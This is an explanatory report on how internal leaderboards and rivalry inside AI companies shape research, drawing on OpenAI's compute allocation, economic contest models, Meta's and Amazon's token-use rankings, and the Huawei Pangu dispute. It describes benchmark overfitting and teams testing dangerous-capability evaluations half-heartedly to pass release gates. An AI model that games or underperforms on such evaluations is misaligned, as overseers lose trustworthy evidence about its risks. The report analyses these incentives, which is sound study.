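# Internal leaderboards and rivalry between research teams in AI companies, and their effects on progress and safety

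## How ranking and rivalry work inside an AI company

Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta use scores to guide much of their work on large AI models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A leaderboard ranks models, teams or people by a score that the competitors can see. Some leaderboards are public, and companies advertise their places on them. Others are internal, and managers consult them when deciding which version of a model to release, which research to fund or, in some firms, which employees to reward.

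Rankings of this kind set colleagues against each other. Internal rivalry, meaning competition between teams or people under the same management, may make them work faster and give up weak ideas sooner. It may also pull effort toward whatever the score covers and away from safety work, which is hard to score. Economists modeled both effects in papers published in 1981 and 1991, and their work is still a good guide to when a contest helps or harms a firm.

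### What the teams compete for

Large developers divide the work of making a model among specialised groups. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described how his company does this in an interview with Latent Space, *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026). One organisation does pretraining, which gives the model broad knowledge of the world by training it on an enormous body of data. Another does reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to reason with that knowledge by having it attempt problems and rewarding good answers. A third handles alignment and post-training, the later rounds of training that make a model behave as its developer intends. Product teams then turn the model into something people will pay for, and safety teams test it for dangerous abilities and build safeguards.

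Management can redraw the boundaries between teams at will, as OpenAI did when it disbanded its robotics team, which had been competing for resources in its own right. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reported in November that the company had moved its robotics researchers onto other teams. *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026), a Chinese account of the same story, said that the researchers joined the main research organisation under Chen, while the applied robotics and hardware staff went to Applied, a larger division under OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

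Safety staff have moved too. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described a July reorganisation that put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. In the memo announcing it, which WIRED saw, Chen wrote that the demands on safety were growing because the company was training models faster and releasing them more often. A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this. Nobody disputes that separate senior staff now answer for areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

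A safety lead who reports within the research organisation hears about a new model early and can ask for resources alongside other teams. But the executive above that lead is also responsible for research progress, and may have to decide between safety and progress when they conflict.

All these groups want compute, the computing power that a company uses to train, test and run its models. They also want good colleagues, credit, and a place for their method in the next model. Chen told Latent Space that OpenAI's research managers are often the people who did the best research, and that a good researcher has to convince others and get the work into the core roadmap. So a project that gets compute has a better chance of producing a result, a result can get the researchers' method into the next model, and that record helps them get the job of deciding who receives compute next.

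### How OpenAI ranks its projects

Chen has also given an unusually detailed public account of compute allocation, the decision on how much compute each team or project receives. In the Core Memory podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), he said that every one to two months he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. The research staff numbered about 500. Chen treats the resulting allocation as a message to them, since people learn the company's priorities from who gets the chips as well as from what the leaders announce. He said the hardest decisions are about projects the company cannot fund for now. Researchers respond by attempting backroom deals, and Chen called them "very creative" at it.

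By June 2026 the leaders had become more directive about large allocations of compute but left some of the small ones to managers. Chen told Latent Space that each research organisation now ties about three to five bets into the main roadmap. Those bets get large blocks of compute, and managers also get flexible pools to use on whatever they believe in. A manager can use a pool to continue work on an idea that the leadership ranked low, which protects the company if the ranking is wrong.

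OpenAI has had at least one idea that needed this sort of protection. While its researchers were developing models that reason step by step, they tracked the models' results in programming contests as an internal evaluation, a test that a company runs on its own models before release and usually does not publish. Chen, a former contestant, told Core Memory about the meeting at which a chart showed that the models had passed his own level. Within a month or two they had passed Pachocki's as well. Researchers with results like that win arguments about compute. At the start of the programme, though, the models scored no better than an average contestant, and a strict ranking by current score would probably have left the work short of resources. Colleagues asked why the company should try something else when its existing approach worked. Chen credits the conviction of Pachocki and of Ilya Sutskever,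 a co-founder, for getting the work going.

*OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, draws on accounts from ten current and former employees. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing credits. Several people said that researchers who did not work on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT, were often refused or given too little compute to validate their ideas. The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, which generate video and images, felt neglected. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led the work on reasoning, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data after training. The leadership turned down his requests for compute and staff, and he left in January 2026 after seven years.

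Chen rejected this account. He said long-term foundational research takes the majority of OpenAI's compute, across hundreds of projects that the researchers themselves started. He had earlier told Core Memory that exploration uses more compute than training the models the company ships.

Both accounts can be true, since most of the exploration may involve language models, but neither side gave figures by project. Tworek's case also doesn't prove that rivalry stopped a good idea. People familiar with the dispute told The Irish Times that Pachocki disagreed with the specific scientific approach and thought the existing architecture was more promising. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a proposal was rejected for political reasons or because it was weak.

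### Benchmarks as a common yardstick

*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces researchers' habit of settling arguments by score to the early 1960s, when several American laboratories were building programs to read handwriting and each tested its program on its own samples. At Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and used them to compare the rival methods. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but its accuracy on the shared data was 19.6%. Highleyman then offered the cards to anyone who would pay for copying and postage, but warned that they were an incomplete standard. Bledsoe trained a program on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten. This was probably the first recorded use of the split between training data and test data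 that machine-learning students now learn.

In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA promoted shared datasets and evaluations under the name the Common Task Framework. In the 2000s Netflix offered a million dollars for the best algorithm to recommend films, and benchmarking became an open competition.

The Bell Labs episode is a strong argument for leaderboards, because a common test exposed a claim that nobody else had been able to check. The test worked partly because the inventors had built their methods before they saw the cards. Once a benchmark circulates, developers can fit their systems to it. Orr and Kang mention a dataset for training language models that contained test examples from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, so a model trained on it could score well because it had already seen the answers. Chen told Latent Space that people at OpenAI speak of "benchmaxing".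 An easy way to do it is to find problems very similar to those in the benchmark and overtrain on them.

Chen said OpenAI partly addresses this problem by continuing to write new evaluations, some with outside organisations, and by separating the people who write them from the people who improve the models. This separation gives the writers a reason to make the evaluations hard.

### The tournament

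Suppose two teams each build a candidate for the same slot in the next model. The winner gets a large prize in compute or promotion, and the loser gets a smaller one. Lazear and Rosen (1981) analysed contests of this form between employees in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. In their model, each contestant's result is the sum of effort and luck. The contestant with the higher result wins, and the margin doesn't affect the prizes.

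Let effort cost a team e²/2, so that each further unit costs more than the one before. Team 1 wins if its lead in effort exceeds whatever advantage in luck team 2 happens to have. Write G for the cumulative distribution of that difference in luck, and g for its density. Team 1's chance of winning is then G(e₁ − e₂), and its expected payoff is

W₂ + (W₁ − W₂)·G(e₁ − e₂) − e₁²/2.

The team adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens where e₁ = (W₁ − W₂)·g(e₁ − e₂). Team 2 faces the same problem. With equal costs both settle on the same effort, the difference between them is zero, and

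e = (W₁ − W₂)·g(0).

The prize gap matters because teams will do more to come first when they gain more from it. The term g(0) measures how often luck leaves two equally hard-working teams almost level, so that a little more work would change the result. If the score is very noisy, luck usually separates the teams by a wide margin, and an extra weekend of work seldom changes the order. Near-ties are common when the score is precise, so the extra work is more likely to affect which team wins.

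If each team's luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, g(0) equals 1/(2σ√π). With a prize gap of 4 and σ = 1, each team puts in about 1.13 units of effort. Doubling the gap raises effort to 2.26, while doubling σ instead lowers it to 0.56. A manager who wants more effort can therefore widen the prize gap or use a less noisy test.

When two evenly matched teams both work harder, each still wins half the time, and the company gets the benefit of the extra work. Lazear and Rosen show that a contest with well-chosen prizes is as efficient as paying people for what they produce, provided the workers do not mind risk. A contest can also cost less to run, because a manager may be able to tell which of two results is better without knowing what either is worth. Their example is an executive whose salary triples on promotion to president. The raise gives every vice-president a reason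 to work, even though the new president has not suddenly become more skilled. Research managers who are promoted for their past results are in a similar contest.

More precision is not always better, however, because, as Lazear and Rosen put it, "contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor." If σ falls to 0.25 in the example above, the formula gives an effort of 4.5, which costs each team about 10 for an even chance of winning a prize only 4 larger than the loser's. A team would do better to stop trying and collect the loser's prize, so the equilibrium no longer holds.

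Their contestants also work separately and cannot help or hinder each other, whereas teams in an AI company share code, data and half-finished results. A wide prize gap means a team has more to lose by helping a rival. Chen saw something like this as a Wall Street trader before joining OpenAI. He told Core Memory that a trader's first instinct on discovering something was to keep it from as many people as possible, and that colleagues inside one firm did not much trust each other.

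The tournament model's most important assumption for safety is that a contestant's result is what the employer sells, plus luck, so effort that raises the score is useful by definition.

### Two tasks and one reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, dropped that assumption. In their model, an employee has several tasks, or one task with several aspects, and the employer can measure some better than others. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the exam, and thought a flat salary would do less damage. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, cheated by giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

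In a simple example, an AI team has 100 hours to divide between raising a benchmark score (a hours) and safety checks (s hours). The company values the outcome at √a + √s, so the first hours on either task do more good than later ones. The best split is 50/50, which is worth 2√50, or about 14.1.

Now suppose the company rewards the team for √a + 0.2√s, because benchmark results are much easier to see than careful safety checks. The team moves hours toward the score until the last hour on each task earns the same reward. That happens when √s = 0.2√a, so s is 4% of a. The team spends about 96 hours on the score and 4 on safety, and the company gets 11.8.

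This looks like success on the leaderboard, where the score component, √a, rises 39%, from 7.1 to 9.8. The safety component falls 72%, from 7.1 to 2.0, but no ranking shows it. Nobody on the team has cheated or lied, and the result doesn't require anyone to think safety is unimportant.

The damage depends heavily on how lopsided the reward is. If safety has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the team spends 20% of its time on safety and the company gets 13.4, only 5% below the best possible result. If safety has no weight, the company gets 10.

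Together, the two models give a rough test of whether a contest benefits the company. A tournament can make the team work longer, and longer hours can offset a bad split between benchmark work and safety. But at a split of 96 to 4, the team would need 144 hours to give the company what 100 evenly split hours give, and it would still spend fewer than 6 of them on safety. The calculation also favors the contest because it assumes that a better score can make up for a missed hazard, although a high benchmark result does not compensate the people harmed by a dangerous release.

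One might answer that the company should simply reward safety more. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why this is difficult. In their model the joint gain to employer and employee is

B(t) − C(t) − ½·r·αᵀΣα,

where t lists the efforts on the various tasks, B is their value to the employer, C is their cost to the employee, α lists the rates of reward, Σ describes the noise in the measurements and r is the employee's dislike of risk. The last term is the price of rewarding people for numbers that partly reflect chance. Strong pay for a badly measured task makes that term large, so the employer keeps it weak. But then strong pay for the well-measured task will drain hours from the other, and the employer has reason to weaken that as well. In some conditions the best contract is a fixed wage, even where good measures of output exist.

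Instead of weakening rewards, a company can set rules or redesign jobs. A rule could require the team to spend at least 25 hours on safety. The team would spend exactly 25, and the company would get 13.7. Or the company can put the measurable tasks in one job and the unmeasurable ones in another, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. Two teams of 50 hours each, one working on the score and one on safety, would bring the company back to 14.1. This is the economic case for a separate safety team, and for OpenAI's separation of evaluation writers from model builders. It holds only if the hours stay divided. If both teams must bid for compute every couple of months and benchmark gains decide who gets it, the safety team again has a reason to move hours from safety to the score.

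In the example, an hour spent on the score improves the model, but in practice it may not. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for raising it. Benchmaxing and the teacher in Greenville are both examples. In the multitask problem, the score rises honestly while other work goes undone, whereas under Goodhart's law the score itself becomes less reliable, and a manager who relies on it may back the wrong project. A team can inflate its score without training on the answers by testing many variants and reporting the best result, which is partly luck.

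### Internal rivalry, the external race and safety shortcuts

Every remedy so far has needed someone with authority over both rivals. Chen and Pachocki can change the ranking, merge two teams or set compute aside, but nobody has that authority over OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These companies are in an external race, meaning a competition between companies or countries with no common management, and a company that slows down alone is the only one put at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted Anthropic's October filing for its share sale to mean that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but considered the rest of its plan for pacing AI development useless unless the whole industry joined.

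Competition between AI companies also affects how much is at stake in the rivalry within them. In an interview published on 1 December 2025, Chen told Core Memory that a lab should not chase small updates that put it ahead for a few weeks. The Irish Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" that month over the need to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks. Teams whose work had little to do with ChatGPT were already finding compute hard to get. Executives can still choose how to pass such pressure on to their teams, so a company cannot fairly blame its rivals for every internal decision.

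Harm from either kind of competition is easy to allege, so this report defines it narrowly. A company or team takes a safety shortcut when it skips, shortens or overrules a safety test, safeguard, record or disclosure to save time or win a comparison. Moving safety staff to a new manager is not a shortcut, though it may make one more likely. Refusing compute to a safety research project is not one either, unless it causes the company to omit a test or safeguard it was obliged to carry out. Automating a test so that it checks the same things in half the time is also not a shortcut. The 96/4 team is harder to classify. It took shortcuts if its 4 hours left out checks that the company's own rules required. If the rules required no checks, the fault lies with the reward and whoever set it.

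A misleading score becomes a safety failure when someone relies on it to decide whether a model is safe to release, how much protection it needs, or whether to trust it with work where a mistake could injure people. A company that inflates its result on a mathematics benchmark deceives customers and perhaps its own managers, but the usual harm is wasted money. The clearest case of a safety failure involves a release gate, a check that a model must pass before the company may release it. The misleading score can also be too low. On a test of hacking ability or knowledge of biological weapons, a team that wants to release its model benefits from a low score and can get one by testing half-heartedly.

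## Meta's 2026 ranking of employees by AI use

In April 2026, The Information reported that a Meta employee had built an intranet page that ranked colleagues by how much AI they used. The employee called it Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), the page tracked more than 85,000 staff, listed the 250 heaviest users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Neither Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, nor Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, made the list.

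The page counted tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters, so a prompt of one or two sentences is about 30 tokens. Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average for an employee, and averaged more than 100,000 tokens a second over that period.

Totals this large come from agents rather than typing. An agent is a program that carries out a task by calling a model many times, and it resends much of the same material at each step. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from the software company JetBrains and found that a typical call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it got back. An employee could therefore climb the ranking by leaving agents running. Some did so for hours, according to The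 Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. Others told agents to make meaningless changes to code, or set transcription bots running, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta's Claudeonomics AI token leaderboard was taken down* (2026). People in Silicon Valley call running up tokens to look productive "tokenmaxxing".

The top user alone would have cost Meta $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens, a price Munis took from one of Anthropic's models. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely estimated that the whole company's use over the 30 days would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and guessed that a discount might reduce this to something over $100 million. The company's total would be $300 million at Munis's price. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that people at the top of the ranking were producing throwaway work, and that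 anyone could confirm this by opening their prompt logs.

The page went down two days after The Information's story. By then its total had reached 73.7 trillion, according to The State of AI's *Meta caps employee AI usage*. According to the closing notice, the page was taken down because its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta said that the employee had acted without a request from management. The closure is therefore poor evidence that Meta thought the ranking was harmful. One long-serving engineer suspected that the company had wanted the extra use, because records of staff working with agents could help train Meta's next coding model. This was a guess, but Meta did plan that spring to train AI on its employees' keystrokes, though it later paused the programme.

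### Titles, bonuses and free tokens

Claudeonomics offered no prize beyond its titles, but Meta's staff had other reasons to care about their token counts. Janelle Gale, the company's head of people, had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. AI use then became a formal part of performance reviews, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) and Mann and Holmes's *Meta Officially Ties Employee Performance to AI Usage* in The Information. The review system, which Meta overhauled in January, offered the highest performers bonuses of 200% or more. The company also kept an official dashboard of token use for software engineers, and WIRED found that heavy use went with labels such as "AI Native". Employees who ranked low on the unofficial Claudeonomics leaderboard could reasonably worry that a manager would notice.

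The tournament model helps explain why even a small reward could be enough. If effort costs each contestant c·e²/2 instead of e²/2, two equal rivals settle at

e = (W₁ − W₂)·g(0)/c.

Meta paid for the tokens, and an employee could leave an agent running overnight with almost no effort, so c was tiny. If c falls to a hundredth of its former value, employees will use the same number of tokens for a prize a hundredth as large. Research teams competing on a benchmark have a stronger reason to stop because they spend more of their own time, but their company also pays for their compute.

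Meta's executives soon began discouraging some of the AI use that the ranking had encouraged. Bosworth had said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive, adding, "Keep doing it. No limit." But in an April memo he told staff not to use AI tools just for the sake of using them. By June Meta was reportedly reining in spending on AI tools, including Anthropic's. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) describes this and similar efforts at AT&T, Uber and Walmart. The Financial Times reported that month that Google was limiting the tokens it supplied to Meta, so wasteful use could now leave less capacity for useful work.

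In September Meta told engineers that token counts and AI adoption dashboards would no longer affect their evaluations, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*. The ranking was also gone by then, but employees told WIRED that their token use was still surging because they were trying out Hatch, a new in-house agent.

In July, about two dozen employees sued over Meta's May layoffs, saying that the old AI usage metrics had counted against people on medical or parental leave, who could not accumulate token usage. Meta disputes their account, which Shopifreaks reported in *Meta stops grading employees on how much AI they use* (2026).

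### Amazon's assurance

Amazon comes closer to a test of ranking that isn't tied to pay, because it told staff that token statistics would not count in performance reviews. It had set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and had begun tracking token use on internal leaderboards. The Decoder's *Tokenmaxxing spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, drawing on the Financial Times, described employees who used MeshClaw, a company tool for building agents, on unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts.

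Several of them doubted the assurance and worried that managers watched the numbers anyway, according to Roytburg (2026) in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*. HCAMag reported that Amazon at first let all staff see team-wide statistics, then restricted them to employees and their managers. The change made it harder to show off to colleagues, but managers could still see the statistics.

Amazon employees had built another ranking, Kirorank, named after the company's coding assistant, Kiro. Amazon closed it in May after people had put agents on needless work to move up, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. The rewards were badges on the company's internal network, Tech Newsday reported in *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI", as quoted in HR Brew's *Amazon cautions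 employees against tokenmaxxing as companies grapple with growing AI costs*. A spokesperson said the tracker was informal and had never had that purpose, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026).

Amazon's internal announcement said it was closing the leaderboard because it had achieved its goal of getting people to use AI. In *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*, employees told 404 Media that the reason was that it was expensive and easy to cheat. Some admitted to cheating, and one did so after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough. The count clearly mattered for that person, whatever the rule about reviews. Neither company's experience can therefore separate the desire for status from fear for one's job. Experiments that rank people without paying them do this better.

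### Rankings and quotas elsewhere

OpenAI had an employee leaderboard too. Munis reported that its top user consumed 210 billion tokens in one week of March, about three times the daily rate of Meta's leader. Microsoft has had a leaderboard since January 2026. Gergely found some of its most senior engineers in the top five, although people at that level had generally written little code before. Gergely also found vice-presidents in the top 20, even though their days were full of meetings.

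A newer Microsoft engineer, who had no hope of ranking high, admitted to tokenmaxxing for fear of seeming to use too little AI. The engineer asked agents questions that the documentation already answered and had them build prototypes to throw away. At Salesforce, a desktop tool showed each engineer a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Staff could also look up any colleague's total. Many worked out how much spending would put them slightly above average and used enough tokens to reach it. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising even though nobody is trying to rank first.

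When Steve Yegge, a veteran software engineer, publicly called Google's adoption of AI shallow, the company answered that 40,000 of its people used agents every week. Yegge wanted to count only those who used four million tokens a day. Agarwal and colleagues, who recount the exchange, point out that both could be right, since a company can have many light users and few heavy ones. But counting users doesn't rank named colleagues against each other, so the exchange is not evidence that Google had a ranking like Meta's.

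### Waste, and some outages

Most of the harm that staff described at these companies was wasted money and computing power. However, one developer at Meta told Gergely that careless AI-written code seemed to have caused some outages, and that a person behind one of them appeared to care more about volume than quality. This is one insider's impression, and it concerns the general pressure to use AI as much as the ranking. The complaint about Amazon's MeshClaw agents was that people used them to pad their token counts, but the agents could also deploy code and sort email, so running one only for its token count could have done other harm.

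None of this amounts to a safety shortcut, because the ranking had no bearing on whether a model was safe to release. Claudeonomics ranked employees of every kind rather than research teams. A place on it won nobody compute or a slot in the next model, and a false score could at worst mislead a manager about an employee. The case is still useful because it shows people inflating their scores on a literal leaderboard that had no official prize.

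### Do heavier users produce more?

Defenders of such rankings usually argue that people need a push to try new tools. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticised Amazon's approach but told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. Shopify, an e-commerce company, built a leaderboard for this purpose in 2025, the earliest that Gergely knows of. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, asked the top spenders what they were building, which would have made padding their usage embarrassing. He later renamed the board a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition for first place. A circuit breaker now cuts off anyone whose spending jumps within a day until they confirm it was deliberate. It has caught runaway agents and exposed faults in the company's systems. Thawar said the scheme worked well but gave no figure for extra output.

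Agarwal and colleagues have the best data on that. They followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks and compared each person's token use with their commits, or recorded changes to the code. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, commits were about 10% higher, with a plausible range of 2% to 25%. This compares each engineer with their own other weeks, which removes the effect of lasting differences in job and skill. Engineers who used twice as many tokens as their colleagues made about 8% more commits. If that link held far beyond the range of most of the JetBrains data, someone who used 400 times as many tokens as a colleague would make only about twice as many commits. JetBrains had set no spending target, so gaming is unlikely to explain why the link was so weak.

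However, much useful work does not appear in commits. In a separate survey at the company, technical staff reported using agents for something other than coding, such as analysis or planning, in 89% of their evaluations, and estimated a median time saving of 10 hours a week. People can misjudge how much time they save. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomised trial of early-2025 tools in which developers took 19% longer with AI but thought they had been faster.

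They also cite a company that ordered its engineers to double the amount of code they merged into its products. Output rose 2.09-fold, and AI spending rose at least twentyfold. That could still be worthwhile if the company was spending little on AI to begin with. If salaries are 100 and tokens start at 1, a twentyfold rise in token spending takes the combined bill from 101 to 120 for twice the output. If tokens start at 20, the bill goes from 120 to 500, and each unit of output costs twice as much as before. The case for pushing people to use more AI is therefore stronger when they use little, but a ranking gives its titles to those who already use the most.

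Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) tested this half-of-salary rule in simulations of mixed teams of people and agents. The rule was roughly right, but the best level of spending depended on how capable the agents were, how fast the project moved and how much bugs cost. The teams that spent the most on agents relative to developers were those simulated with pessimistic assumptions about the agents. In more than half of the scenarios, these teams cost at least as much as a team with no agents, so a large token bill can mean that the agents are poor value.

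In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated employees by having a language model play a supervisor who either kept asking an agent for more work or tried to get a correct result with few tokens. On a set of real software repairs, the high-use supervisors solved 48.8% of tasks with about 21,100 tokens each, and the low-use supervisors solved 48.2% with 9,400. But on the hardest repairs, the high-use supervisors solved 39.8% and the low-use supervisors 25.0%, because stopping early also cut out useful revision. The researchers told the simulated supervisors how to behave, so the result doesn't show that a ranking would make real people act this way. It does suggest that a manager who punishes high use may discourage persistence on hard problems, which token counts don't separate from padding.

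Amazon has tried to measure employees' AI use without making it a competition. In an October memo that Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, Terk Terkowitz, a vice-president and engineer, called token counts a "deeply flawed" gauge of productivity, but wrote that the company's measures of AI use still "correlate well with the outputs that matter". He said managers should compare the lightest and heaviest users on their teams, find out why the lightest use so little, and check whether the heaviest users' output is rising with their usage. At JetBrains, an engineer near the top of the usage range used 71 times as many tokens as one near the bottom, and the same people stayed near the top from week to week. Managers who make Amazon's comparison will therefore learn mostly about working habits unless they also look at what the tokens produced.

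## Huawei's Pangu teams and the disputed origin of their models

In July 2025 an anonymous writer who claimed to work at Huawei alleged that a research team there had passed off other companies' models as its own and won bonuses and compute with the results. Huawei had already denied a similar accusation from outsiders, and neither side has published proof.

### The release and the fingerprint

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model that anyone could download. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), a technical report by Huawei's Pangu Team, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. It sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses only 16 billion parameters per token. The team reported that it trained the model on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 of Huawei's own Ascend chips, and that the model beat several open models, including Alibaba's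 Qwen3-32B. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, US export restrictions were limiting China's access to Nvidia's chips, and Huawei wanted to show that models trained on Ascend could compete.

Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B model. Upcycling means copying an ordinary model's weights (its parameters) into a mixture of experts and then training the resulting model further.

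Each layer of such a model has four matrices that control attention, the mechanism by which the model relates tokens to one another. For each kind of matrix, the researchers computed the standard deviation σ of the numbers in every layer, which gave them a sequence

S = (σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L)

with one value per layer. They then calculated the correlation between Pangu's sequence and Qwen's. The four results were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models in their comparison scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. The sequences also stayed similar in models whose descent was public knowledge, including one that its developers had upcycled from Qwen-1.8B.

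*Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that some commenters on Chinese developer forums thought standard deviations were too crude to show copying. Their objection was reasonable, because a correlation compares only the shapes of two sequences. If the standard deviation rises steadily with depth in two unrelated models, the correlation will be close to 1 even if the rise is twice as fast in one of them. Most other pairs scored lower, which counts against that explanation here, but a comparison of twelve models can't establish how often unrelated ones would reach 0.927.

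Other researchers have since tested the method on more models. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, ran it on a benchmark of models of known origin. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, it caught 99.2% of related ones. But the method gives a similarity score, not the probability of a coincidence, so someone has to calibrate the threshold first. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that it gave high scores to models built from the same base. But the scores of independently trained models overlapped substantially with those of models from the same series, even around 0.92 on a normalised scale that isn't directly comparable with HonestAGI's figure. HonestAGI's score of 0.927 is therefore a good reason to ask for Huawei's training records, but it doesn't prove copying. It certainly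 can't support Yoon and colleagues' further claim that the model's main contributors probably knew of misconduct.

### Huawei's denial

Huawei's AI research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. HonestAGI had cited as evidence a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in the released code. *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025) reported the lab's reply that some basic components drew on other models' open-source code and that it had marked the copyright as the licences required. This reasonably explains the notice, since a company can reuse Alibaba's code and still train its own weights from random numbers, but it doesn't obviously explain why the weights should look alike.

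The lab's director gave colleagues a slightly different answer. According to *Huawei Ex-Staff Draw Capital as AI Agent Startup Secures Angel Funding* (Li, 2026), the director said in an internal reply that Pangu was not developed entirely from scratch, but that its open-source components came from public communities and infringed nobody's rights. The reply is consistent with the public denial if "components" meant code, but not if it included trained weights.

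### The anonymous account

On 6 July a self-described member of the Pangu team published *盘古之殇* ("The Sorrow of Pangu") on GitHub. The author said part of the account came from colleagues, and offered no internal records for fear of being identified. Everything in the next four paragraphs is that person's allegation.

The author's team was responsible for Huawei's main language models, and it struggled. Its first tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, used a whole token for every character, digit and space. A 230-billion-parameter model failed in training, while Alibaba and other Chinese companies pulled ahead. Managers set deadlines and gathered staff in Suzhou, where they worked Saturdays and lived in hotels, some for a month or two at a time.

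At the team's lowest point, another team, from a small-model laboratory, presented a new version of the company's 135-billion-parameter model. It said it had adapted the old version with only a few hundred billion tokens of training, and average scores were up by about ten points. Colleagues who examined the model concluded that the small-model team had instead continued training Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B. The new model had 82 layers, down from 107 in the old one, and was still named Qwen in the code. Senior managers, who didn't understand the technology, assumed somebody had invented a better algorithm. The small-model team received commendations and bonuses, then passed the model to the author's team to maintain. Huawei supplied it to its product divisions and outside customers.

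Huawei required its model builders to record versions and lineage, which slowed them down. The small-model team never seemed bound by these rules and could use as much compute as it liked. It also took the other team's data and code. Some staff wanted to report this, but the author heard that managers had stopped them because good results helped the managers too.

The small-model team later built Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen 2.5 14B, and within days of training it matched the other team's 38-billion-parameter model on internal evaluations. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, Huawei began work on a model with 718 billion parameters. The small-model team continued training DeepSeek V3, while colleagues trained a model of the same size from scratch. The from-scratch project ran into many problems and survived only because its leader insisted.

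Details such as layer counts and names in the code make the account more credible than a general complaint. Huawei could check them against its own files, but outsiders can't check most of them. The author wrote two days after HonestAGI's post, so the account's agreement with it about Qwen 2.5 14B is not independent confirmation. The author was also angry about lost credit, and conceded that HonestAGI's analysis might not be strong enough.

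The author claimed that the small-model team used more compute to disguise Pangu Pro MoE's origin than it would have needed to train a similar model from scratch. If so, starting from an existing model saved no compute overall. It could still have benefited the team, because the team got good scores within days and used most of the compute later.

### What a score leaves out

Suppose one team trains a model from scratch that scores 60, while another takes an outside model that already scores 68, trains it briefly and reaches 70. An internal evaluation that tests only the finished models puts the second team ten points ahead, though it contributed two points and the first team contributed 60. If managers allocate compute by score, the second team gets more, and the first has less to help it catch up before the next review.

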